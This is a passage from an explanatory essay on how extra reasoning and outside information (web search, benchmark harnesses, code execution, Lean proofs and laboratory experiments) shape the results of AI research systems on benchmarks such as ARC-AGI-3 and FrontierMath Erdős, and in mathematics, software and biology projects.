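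Once the model has the date, however, it can calculate the weekday (a Thursday). If it gives the wrong weekday, the user can't tell whether it lacked the date or miscalculated. She can find out by supplying the date and asking again, and then by giving the model more time.

Several benchmarks apply this kind of comparison to whole sets of questions. OpenAI's SimpleQA consists of short factual questions, each with one undisputed answer. Without web access, a model's score depends mostly on the facts it has stored. Thinking can help the model work out a few answers, as with the year of William's death, or notice that it doesn't know. With web access the task is much easier, because some page usually states the answer.

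The questions in BrowseComp, also from OpenAI, have answers that are hard to find on the web but easy to check. Suppose a question gives four clues to one research paper out of 1,000,000, and each clue fits one paper in 100. Searching on one clue leaves about 10,000 papers, and searching on two leaves about 100, which a system could read. If the model never saw the paper, thinking longer can't replace the search. But thinking helps the model pick clues that a search engine can handle, so the value of outside information here depends on the core that searches for it.

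Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of expert-level questions from many academic subjects, includes some questions that need facts and others that need long calculations, which makes the difference between scores with and without tools harder to interpret. If the tools include both web search and a Python interpreter, some of the gain may come from computation that the model could have done itself with enough calls. A fair comparison would use the same model at the same effort and add one tool at a time. It would also have to keep the search from returning published copies of the questions with their answers.

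### A small core that looks up the rest

If a system can look facts up, its core may not need to store them. In 2025 Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, used the name "cognitive core" for a model with a few billion parameters that gives up encyclopedic knowledge to gain ability. For example, the model would vaguely recognise William the Conqueror's name and look up the date of his death. In 2018 Christiano had also expected a core to query the world, but he doubted that anyone would find one that was highly competent from the start, whereas Karpathy wanted the small core itself to reason well.

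Han, Pari and colleagues (2025), in *General Intelligence Requires Reward-based Pretraining*, proposed a way to build such a core. They think that ordinary pre-training ties a model's reasoning to the particular texts it has seen. For example, many models told to write Python that counts list positions from 1 still count from 0, as Python normally does. Han and colleagues would instead train a reasoning network by reinforcement learning from the start, let it see only a short stretch of text at a time, and have it learn to read from and write to a large external memory.

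They tested existing models on simple tasks in two obscure programming languages. The prompt contained the full rules of the language and worked examples, so the models did not need to look anything up. One language, often abbreviated to BF, has only eight commands. To print "hi", a program can raise a memory cell from 0 to 104, the code for "h", print it, add one and print again. The other, Befunge, can print a word by listing its letters in reverse between quotation marks and adding a print command for each letter.

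With ten worked examples instead of one, the 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 Coder printed 94% of two-letter words correctly in Befunge, up from 8%. In BF, its score fell from 3% to 2%. The reason may be that adapting a Befunge example to a new word only requires changing the letters, while a BF program needs new arithmetic for every word. OpenAI's reasoning model o1 printed 65% of words correctly in BF with ten examples and wrote programs that copied a five-character string 95% of the time. It wrote a program that sorted five items only 1% of the time. In Befunge, no model wrote a working program for factorials, and only one wrote a working program for Fibonacci numbers, succeeding 2% of the time.

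Han and colleagues concluded that these models' reasoning depends too much on familiar material, and that training should separate reasoning from that material. The results are also evidence against a small core. Every model was given the complete rules of BF and could already sort a list in Python, yet almost none could sort one in BF. If models that understand sorting can't write a working program from the rules, a core that looks everything up will often find the right information and still fail. It may need practice, which training stores in its weights. These models were from 2024, and o1's lead suggests that more reasoning, or training in how to reason, narrows the gap.

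Han and colleagues found support for training from scratch in Go on a 9 by 9 board. They compared a program that first imitated games by 100 top players with one that learned only by reinforcement, and reported that the early imitation restricted what the program could discover later. This fits AlphaGo Zero's result on the full board. But a language model that starts from nothing has far more to explore than a Go program. A vocabulary of 40,000 tokens allows about 10⁴⁶ ten-token answers, so a random start would almost never earn a reward. Han and colleagues therefore propose starting with artificial tasks that use few symbols. With 20 symbols there are about ten trillion ten-symbol answers, and shorter tasks have far fewer.

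The strongest case for a small core comes from the ARC puzzles. According to *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026), a news report on that year's competition, a model with 76 million parameters, trained from scratch, scored 35.69% on the public leaderboard for ARC-AGI-2. Claude Opus 4.5 had scored about the same on its own a year earlier, though not necessarily on the same puzzles. The winning system, built by Yi-Chia Chen, solved 91.25%. It ran on an open-source model without internet access, according to *Österreichische KI-Forschungsinitiative gewinnt internationalen KI ARC Prize* (2026), a press release from her team. But the organisers designed these puzzles to need little knowledge, and competitors built their systems for this one format. The results show that a small network can be good at finding rules in grids, but not that the same network could plan a web search on medieval history.

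Such a search also requires knowledge. In William's time England used the Julian calendar, in which 9 September 1087 was a Thursday. The rules of the modern calendar, extended backwards, give a Friday. A core with no knowledge of the Julian calendar could look up the date, do the arithmetic correctly and answer Friday. It would have no reason to search again, because nothing in the question suggests that it needs more information. To find the missing fact in an encyclopedia, the core has to store at least a hint that calendars changed.

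### Rules that a player has to discover

ARC-AGI-3, which ARC Prize launched in March 2026, consists of small turn-based games without instructions. The player sees a grid of coloured cells, chooses an action and sees what changes. It has to work out what the controls do and what counts as winning, and then plan how to win. The games require only basic knowledge, and people can solve all of them.

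In ARC-AGI-3, the player gets information about the game by acting. Unlike a chess program, which has the rules, the player learns what a control does only by using it. The score reflects this by comparing the player's number of actions with a human baseline, so finishing every level is not enough for 100%. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from the game logs that the average human tester scored 48%.

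GPT-6 Astra combined the two kinds of work in the notes it wrote while playing. In one game it recorded which point on the grid shortened one coloured mechanism, which lengthened another and which rotated part of the scene. It could have learned these facts only from the game. It then wrote down an order of moves that can be computed from them, extending one mechanism to length 3, retracting another to 2 and shortening the first to 1.

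ARC Prize had expected AI systems to need many more actions than people, even when they solved a game. It tested about 500 members of the public and set the human baseline for each level at the median number of actions among those who completed it. In the runs that preserved its reasoning, Astra at maximum effort used fewer actions than the baseline on 96.0% of levels, and 51.7% fewer on average. In these games, a strong core can therefore need only about half as many queries as a typical person. However, the games are easier to learn from than most of the world, because every game has a fixed goal and the same action in the same situation always has the same result. Laboratory trials, for example, are slower and give noisier results.

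A model that reasons well about given information may still be bad at gathering it. ARC Prize's *Results* lists models that do well on the static puzzles of ARC-AGI-2 but badly on interactive puzzles.

| Model | Date (2026) | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 | July | 92.5% | 7.78% |
| Claude Opus 5 | July | 90.4% | 30.16% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | September | 83.9% | 72.44% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, October version | October | 78.1% | 5.81% |
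| Inkling 2 Small | November | 81.7% | 2.55% |

Inkling 2 Small, from Thinking Machines, trails Claude Sonnet 5.5 by 2.2 points on the static puzzles but by almost 70 on the games. Some of that difference may come from the software around the models, since the list doesn't give the testing conditions for each score. Such software mattered a lot for GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest version of GPT-5.6.

### Keeping what the player has learned

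A harness is the software that connects a model to a task. It passes each screen to the model, sends the model's action back to the task, and controls how much of the past the model sees at the next call. OpenAI investigated why GPT-5.6 Sol scored only 7.8% and found two problems in ARC Prize's harness. After every action, the harness discarded the model's private reasoning and kept only the past moves and brief notes. When the record grew beyond 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest part.

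The private reasoning followed mostly from the screens and the core, so the model could in principle work it out again by making more calls. Dropping old screens, however, removes observations. If each screen is a grid of 64 by 64 cells written as one character per cell, 175,000 characters hold at most 42 screens. Suppose a game has six unlabelled controls and five levels. A player who remembers what each control does needs six test actions, while one who forgets before each new level needs 30, and every action counts toward the score.

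OpenAI then kept the private reasoning between actions and replaced the cut-off with compaction, in which the model summarises a long conversation and continues from the summary. On the public games, GPT-5.6 Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it used a sixth as many output tokens. It completed all six levels of one game in which no leading model had got past the first level with ARC Prize's harness. OpenAI had an obvious interest in a higher score, but the core and the games were the same in both tests.

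When GPT-6 Astra came out in September, ARC Prize tested it with two harnesses. The Standard harness lets a model carry forward only the notes it chooses to write, while the Provider Adapter harness preserves the model's private reasoning and uses compaction. The table gives Astra's score on ARC Prize's semi-private games and the cost of the whole run at each effort setting.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
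|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2%, $49,791 | 96.7%, $23,457 |
| Low | 17.5%, $38,166 | 98.0%, $21,298 |
| Medium | 38.6%, $48,090 | 98.4%, $19,285 |
| High | 54.8%, $40,705 | 99.9%, $18,817 |
| Extra high | 59.3%, $37,317 | 98.4%, $18,147 |
| Maximum | 62.7%, $26,098 | 98.6%, $17,332 |

The widely quoted scores of 62.7% and 99.9% are the best in each column and come from different effort settings. At every setting, Astra scored higher with the adapter, at lower cost. On the games it solved both with and without the adapter, Astra ran about 3.7 times as fast with it and used 49% fewer tokens. The adapter gave Astra no hints about the games. According to ARC Prize, the Standard harness already provides all the information needed to solve them and leaves the model to decide what to preserve. The gap therefore comes mostly from Astra failing to keep something it had seen or worked out.

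Extra thinking made up for part of that loss. On the Standard harness, going from low to maximum effort added 45 points, whereas on the adapter all six scores were within about three points of one another. Astra with no reasoning effort on the adapter beat Astra at maximum effort on the Standard harness by 34 points, according to TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*. At the lowest setting the model presumably produces little private reasoning for the adapter to preserve. If so, most of the 61.5-point gain at that setting came from how the adapter handled the rest of the record. The published scores combine the effects of the two features, so they can't confirm this.

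The choice of harness also affects comparisons between models. OpenAI announced in *GPT-6 Astra* that the model had saturated ARC-AGI-3 with a score of 99.9%, and many reports compared this with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, which came from the Standard harness. Astra scored 62.7% on that harness, still eight times Sol's score. François Chollet, who devised the ARC puzzles, told The Decoder that general-purpose settings available to every customer are fair if testers report the settings and costs. He ruled out harnesses that are built for the benchmark or contain knowledge of its format.

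By December, newer models had raised the Standard scores without closing the gap. All the Standard scores below except the first come from Faisal.

| Model | Standard harness | Provider Adapter | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% | 37 points |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% | 48 points |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% | 30 points |

Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 led on the Standard harness with 81.2%, more than 18 points above the best Standard score three months earlier. ARC Prize also lists a score of 97.72% for it, without naming the harness. The newer cores seem to be better at deciding for themselves what to write down, although better play in general would also raise the score.

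Summaries and notes require the model to judge early in a game what will matter later. Alexis Fox and co-authors, who won the competition's 2026 paper prize, instead gave a model the complete history of what it had seen and done and let it search that history with code. The model can then look up an early screen when it turns out to be important, without taking another action in the game.

Code can also replace some of the actions. ARC Prize ran Astra in an experimental harness called PRO-LONG, where it could write and run programs. In a maze game with guards and moving patrols, Astra wrote separate programs to find routes, handle combat and predict the patrols, and it checked its predictions against what happened. Once those predictions are right, the player can try moves in its own copy of the rules, much as in chess. ARC Prize warns that such results reflect the model and its tools together,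 and that its human testers had neither code nor a notepad.

Small models benefit from this too. ARC Prize (2026) gave its first milestone prize for ARC-AGI-3 to Tufa Labs, whose entry was a small open-source language model that played each game by writing and running Python. Tufa Labs later won the final competition with 72.56%. Its system was made for these games, so its score isn't directly comparable to those of general models. Still, the result shows that a suitable harness can make up for much of what a small core lacks, at least when its builder understands the type of task.

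### More thinking, more information, or both

Three of the experiments and the question about William's death allow a comparison of both kinds of help. In the row on William, the core lacks the date and can't do calendar arithmetic in one call, so it has a one-in-seven chance of guessing the weekday. In the programming rows, more thinking means using o1 instead of GPT-4o, and more information means giving ten worked examples instead of one. The two models also differ in training, so the thinking column includes the benefit of a better core. In the last row, more thinking means raising GPT-6 Astra's reasoning effort from none to maximum, and more information means replacing the Standard harness with the adapter, which keeps more of what the game has already revealed.

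| Task | Core with little help | More thinking | More information | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weekday of William's death (worked example) | 14% | 14% | 14% | 100% |
| Printing a word in BF | 2% | 71% | 13% | 65% |
| Printing a word in Befunge | 72% | 70% | 100% | 93% |
| ARC-AGI-3 | 35.2% | 62.7% | 96.7% | 98.6% |

How much extra thinking or outside information helps depends on how much of the other the system already has. Extra thinking raised Astra's score by 27.5 points when the harness kept little of the past and by 1.9 points when it kept more, partly because a score of 96.7% leaves little room to improve. To work out the weekday, a model needs both the date and enough thinking to do the arithmetic, so neither helps alone.

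## Research systems at work in mathematics, software and the laboratory

Nobody knows the answer to a research problem beforehand, whereas the designer of a game or puzzle does. Fields differ in how much outside information a system needs to find the answer. A mathematical proof follows from axioms, so a core that contains them could in principle find it by reasoning alone. How fast a program runs depends on the machine as well as the code. A biologist often can't tell how much protein a new mixture of chemicals will produce until she tries it.

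### Open problems on a fixed budget

The mathematician Paul Erdős posed hundreds of problems. In August 2026, Thomas Bloom, who collects them on a website, picked out 68 conjectures that were still open and he considered especially difficult and interesting. Adamczewski and Bloom (2026), in *FrontierMath Erdős*, gave each of five language models one attempt at each conjecture, with a limit of 72 hours and $300 of computation. The model had to prove or disprove the conjecture in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. It had no network access, but it could run Lean and other mathematical software, hand parts of the work to subagents, and search 476,000 mathematics papers dated 2022 or earlier.

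GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68 problems, while GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Fable 5.1 solved none. Repeated runs suggest the difference was not luck, which could easily have explained a gap of two problems. Astra solved both problems in all ten attempts, each time for less than $300, and the other four models failed in all eight of theirs. All five had the same tools, papers and budget, so the difference was mainly in the core.

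The oldest of the 68 problems asks about sets of whole numbers in which every subset has a different sum. The set 1, 2, 4, 8 is an example, and 3, 5, 6, 7 is another whose largest number is smaller. Erdős conjectured that the largest number in such a set of *n* numbers is always at least some fixed fraction of 2ⁿ. Settling this requires no data from outside mathematics, but listing sets one at a time can't refute it, because the conjecture doesn't specify the fraction. Astra disproved it with a construction that, for any fixed fraction, gives a set whose largest number is below that fraction of 2ⁿ. It found the disproof during the benchmark run, at a cost of $405. Adamczewski and Bloom had metered Astra's spending at the prices of GPT-5.6 Sol, which are about half Astra's own, so its attempts could run past $300. They did not count this disproof towards the score.

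Astra also made further, less systematic attempts with larger budgets and varied set-ups. Across all its attempts, including the benchmark run, it solved five problems at least once.

| Problem | Outcome | Successful attempts | Cost of each success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: sets with different subset sums | disproved | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 74: graphs that are almost two-colourable | disproved | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
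| 126: prime factors of sums of pairs | proved | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 548: trees inside graphs with many edges | proved | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571: growth rates of graphs that avoid a pattern | proved | 1 of 3 | $617 |

All the attempts together cost over $220,000, or about $44,000 per solved problem, compared with about $10,000 per solved problem in the benchmark run. More computation found more proofs, but it made no difference for most of the problems. Astra made 172 attempts on 56 of the unsolved conjectures and never succeeded. If each attempt had even a 2% chance of success, the chance of at least one success would have been about 97%.

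Another benchmark, OEIS Open, tested whether the library and the subagents help on 492 conjectures about sequences of whole numbers. Adamczewski and Bloom report that neither improved accuracy over a basic agent with few tools. The cores had already trained on a great deal of mathematics, so this shows only that they gained nothing from looking up the literature again, not that they could do without it. The subagent result is closer to Christiano's question, because it compares a model that splits its work among helpers with one that works alone.

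Requiring a Lean proof probably makes the scores too low. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) gives the example of the unit-distance conjecture, another Erdős problem, which an OpenAI model resolved in an 18-page proof. The Lean version has 1.2 million lines of code, mostly because Lean's library lacked a deep theorem that the written proof could cite, and a great deal of computation had to take its place.

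The web page for Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* benchmark (2026) lists 17 of the 68 problems as solved by 29 October, two months after the first test. OpenAI produced many of the solutions with a newer core and published them in a single release.

### Training on one problem

Astra's weights stayed fixed while it worked on a conjecture, but Google DeepMind's AlphaProof can keep training during the contest. *Olympiad-Level Formal Mathematical Reasoning with Reinforcement Learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes AlphaProof as inspired by AlphaZero, with proofs in place of games. Lean determines which steps are legal and when a proof is complete. According to Nature Asia (2025), AlphaProof learned from 80 million statements that software had translated into Lean.

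For the hardest problems, AlphaProof generates millions of variants of the problem, such as special cases or versions with an extra assumption, and trains on them. Learning to prove the easier variants helps the network prove harder ones and eventually, perhaps, the original. These are rounds of amplification and distillation in Christiano's sense, all for one problem. They bring in no outside information, because AlphaProof generates the variants itself and Lean checks the proofs.

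At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for secondary-school students, AlphaProof and a companion system for geometry solved four of the six problems, which Google DeepMind (2024) equated with a silver medal. People first had to translate the problems into Lean. The systems needed several days of computation, according to Science Media Centre Spain's *An AI system could win a medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad* (2025), whereas contestants get nine hours. A core that could not solve a hard problem directly therefore solved it after many further rounds, as Christiano expected. But by 2025 those rounds were no longer necessary, as language models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached gold-medal level within the contestants' time limit, writing their proofs in ordinary language.

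### Ten thousand agents, then one

In September 2026, OpenAI announced that an unreleased model had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, using the most computation a company has reported for a single problem. The problem asks whether the smooth flow of a fluid can break down, with speeds growing without limit. International Business Times' *OpenAI Says AI Agents Solved $1M Navier-Stokes Math Problem In 88 Hours* reports that about 10,000 agents worked on it for 88 hours. They exchanged 2.7 million messages and wrote roughly 130 billion tokens, or about 13 million per agent. One agent working at the same pace would have needed a century. HotNews' *OpenAI susține că a rezolvat o problemă de matematică* puts the cost at about $10 million at current prices.

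How much outside information OpenAI used is disputed. It began on 1 September, after hearing rumours that two mathematicians, Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge, had solved a related problem. Such a rumour is useful because it suggests where a large search might succeed. Buckmaster says that OpenAI had heard of their progress before it started, and the two had used Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, in their work. OpenAI denies having seen any of their work before publication or having accessed user data. It also said it was unlikely, but could not rule out, that anonymised data from their use of its products had helped to improve its models. If that happened, some of the mathematicians' ideas were in the core before the first agent began, and nobody outside the company can check whether it did.

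A month later OpenAI published 722 manuscripts on 372 groups of results, produced by the same model. The average result took about as much computation as three hours of ChatGPT Pro thinking, according to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, convert this very roughly into one to 20 million tokens and $100 to $1,000. By that estimate, the Navier–Stokes proof used 6,500 to 130,000 times as many tokens as the average result in the October release. OpenAI said nearly every paper came from one prompt to one agent, as Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* reports. MIT mathematician Andrew Sutherland thinks people should treat this claim as unverified until others can run the model.

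If OpenAI's account is right, most of these results needed a very strong core and a chain of several million calls, but no division of the work among copies. In 2018 Christiano did not expect to find a core that was already highly competent by itself. The release doesn't contradict him, because a system that makes millions of calls per problem is not a core by itself. But it is evidence against the idea that hard problems need a tree of many separate workers.

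The average of three hours covers only successes. OpenAI had posed about 4,000 problems, so the model produced a publishable result on roughly 9% of them. If a failed attempt takes as long as a successful one, each result took about 32 hours of thinking. The model may also stop sooner on hopeless problems, or spend much longer on them, and OpenAI has not published the failures. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that Sutherland wants it to. Willison (2026) had made the same complaint in August about an earlier selection of ten results, noting that OpenAI had not said how many problems it had spent money on without success.

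Adamczewski and Bloom discuss a list of such shortcomings from a 2026 lecture by the mathematician Terence Tao. Companies announce successes and keep quiet about failures, which leaves "a numerator without a denominator". They often don't disclose how much computation they used or how much mathematicians steered the model, and it is hard to tell how much of a solution was already in the literature. Adamczewski and Bloom add that nobody gives different models the same problems. A fixed list of problems with a fixed budget avoids most of these shortcomings, so two solved problems out of 68 are better evidence of what a model can be expected to do than 372 from an unpublished list.

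Many of the October results are also still unverified. About 42% have a Lean proof of the main result. A day after the release, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of one sign error, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). The error broke the argument in one paper, and the other two depended on it. OpenAI repaired 14 other manuscripts, which Leech and colleagues consider normal for new mathematics.

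Errors of this kind spread because the results build on one another. The manuscript on Hilbert's tenth problem for fractions, which asks whether any algorithm can decide which equations have solutions in fractions, relies on two other new results from the same release. If each of the three had an independent 90% chance of being right, there would be a 73% chance that all three are right. The strongest number-theory result is better supported. It shows that the Riemann zeta function, which governs how primes are spaced, has no zeros in a region where mathematicians had never been able to exclude them. It comes with a Lean proof that an outside programmer has rechecked, and Leech and colleagues point out that its statement takes only nine lines. But OpenAI says the result did not come from the standard procedure, so it probably took far more than three hours.

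### What the problem was supposed to mean

Lean can confirm that a proof establishes a given statement, but not that the statement is the one mathematicians had in mind. Knowing what they meant is the main outside information a system for pure mathematics still needs.

In an earlier test described by Adamczewski and Bloom, a proof-search agent worked through 353 Lean statements of Erdős problems and settled nine. One of the problems uses the word "density", meaning the share of all whole numbers that a set contains in the long run. For some sets that share never approaches a single value, so mathematicians distinguish upper, lower and exact density. The agent disproved the claim for exact density and proved it for upper density, and the version with lower density is still open. Further computation cannot determine which of the three Erdős meant, if he meant a particular one.

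The Navier–Stokes proof has a related problem. Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge and his colleagues found that the Lean code does not match the written paper, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*. The computer has therefore not checked the written argument. Hansen thinks the code contains a correct solution, and OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs.

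In late October OpenAI announced a proof that Yang–Mills theory, which underlies particle physics, exists as a rigorous mathematical object. A committee of physicists later released the Lean code. The blog post *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt* argues that the code proves only a weak form of existence, which the official statement of the prize problem explicitly excludes. The criticism concerns which theorem OpenAI proved, not the logic of the proof, so knowing that Lean accepted the code isn't enough to settle it.

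### Programs that a machine has to run

A programmer can often answer a question more easily by running the code. When the program is self-contained, as with the Python interpreter in *Absolute Zero*, running it only saves the core computation, though the saving can be large. A computer carries out a billion simple steps in about a second, while a model writing one token per step at 100 tokens a second would need almost four months. Running the program supplies outside information only when the result depends on something the core doesn't have access to, such as a remote service or the speed of a particular chip.

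*Reflexion* (Shinn and colleagues, 2023) had GPT-4 write programs for 50 hard exercises in the programming language Rust, with and without tests. GPT-4 solved 60% on the first try. When it wrote and ran its own tests, noted what had gone wrong and tried again, it solved 68%. When it reviewed and revised its programs without any tests, it solved only 52%, because it could not tell which programs were already correct and spoiled some of them. Each of these differences amounts to four programs, and today's models are much better at finding their own mistakes. But the drop without tests is consistent with the results from self-training loops, where extra rounds without a reliable check eventually made models worse.

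Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, announced in May 2025, relies entirely on such a check. A person supplies a starting program and a second program that scores any attempt. Gemini models propose changes, a computer runs and scores each new version, and the best versions go into the prompts for the next proposals. The core stays the same while the system builds up a store of better programs. This store is much like the shared document in Ought's relay, except that a machine has tested every entry.

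AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply two 4 by 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications. The schoolbook method takes 64, and Volker Strassen's 1969 method takes 49 when applied twice. Checking the new method requires only arithmetic, so the system found it through computation alone. AlphaEvolve also made a routine used in training Gemini 23% faster. It scored versions of the routine by their running time on Google's own chips, which nobody can predict precisely from the source code, so each trial run was a small experiment.

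Google DeepMind also tested AlphaEvolve on two mathematical tasks with parts of the system removed. Results got worse when the prompts always contained the original program instead of improved versions, and also when a single small model made all the proposals. So AlphaEvolve needed both many steps and a strong core. It also needed a scoring program, and for most problems outside mathematics and computing nobody knows how to write one.

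### Waiting for experiments

In a biology laboratory, the score comes from an experiment that can take days. In December 2025 OpenAI reported that GPT-5 had improved a standard procedure for molecular cloning, in which biologists join pieces of DNA and have bacteria copy them. The model proposed changes to the procedure, scientists at the company Red Queen Bio carried them out, and the model used the results to propose more. After several rounds the procedure was 79 times as efficient as the original. One change added two proteins that help strands of DNA pair up. Biologists had known both proteins for decades, so the idea could have come from the core, but only an experiment could show that the combination worked.

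In a larger project with Ginkgo Bioworks, which OpenAI described in early 2026, GPT-5 used a robotic laboratory to look for cheaper mixtures for making a protein outside living cells. Over six rounds the robots tested more than 36,000 mixtures, and the cost of the protein fell by 40%, from $698 per gram with the best earlier method to $422. After OpenAI gave the model web access and relevant papers, it took three rounds and two months to set the new record.

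Random testing would not have been enough, so the core had to choose which regions to explore. If a mixture has 20 ingredients, each at one of five concentrations, there are about 10¹⁴ combinations, and 36,000 tests cover fewer than one in two billion of them. A better core would still have needed the tests, because the yield depends on interactions between the ingredients that nobody has measured. Time is the scarcest resource, since each round takes about three weeks. A plan of 20 tests that each depend on the last would take over a year, however fast the model runs. The robots saved time by running thousands of tests in parallel in each round.

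Neither project had a control arm, a comparison group that did the same work without the model. The 40% saving is therefore the combined effect of GPT-5, the papers it read and 36,000 experiments. To separate these effects, researchers could run the same number of tests on the same robots, with a standard statistical program or a team of biologists choosing the mixtures. OpenAI compared its result with the best earlier method, whose developers had different equipment. It was also reporting on its own model and chose which projects to publish, so readers can't tell how many similar attempts failed.

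It can be hard to tell where a model's information came from, as a dispute over an enzyme shows. In September 2026 Anthropic announced that Claude had helped to discover a new enzyme system. Researchers in Copenhagen replied that they had been studying it for four years and had shared their findings with Claude. If those findings shaped Claude's answer, the Copenhagen group had already done the decisive experiments, and Claude's contribution may have been to connect the results with other facts. A direct test would be to ask the same model the same question without the group's findings, or to ask an older version if the findings had entered the model's training.
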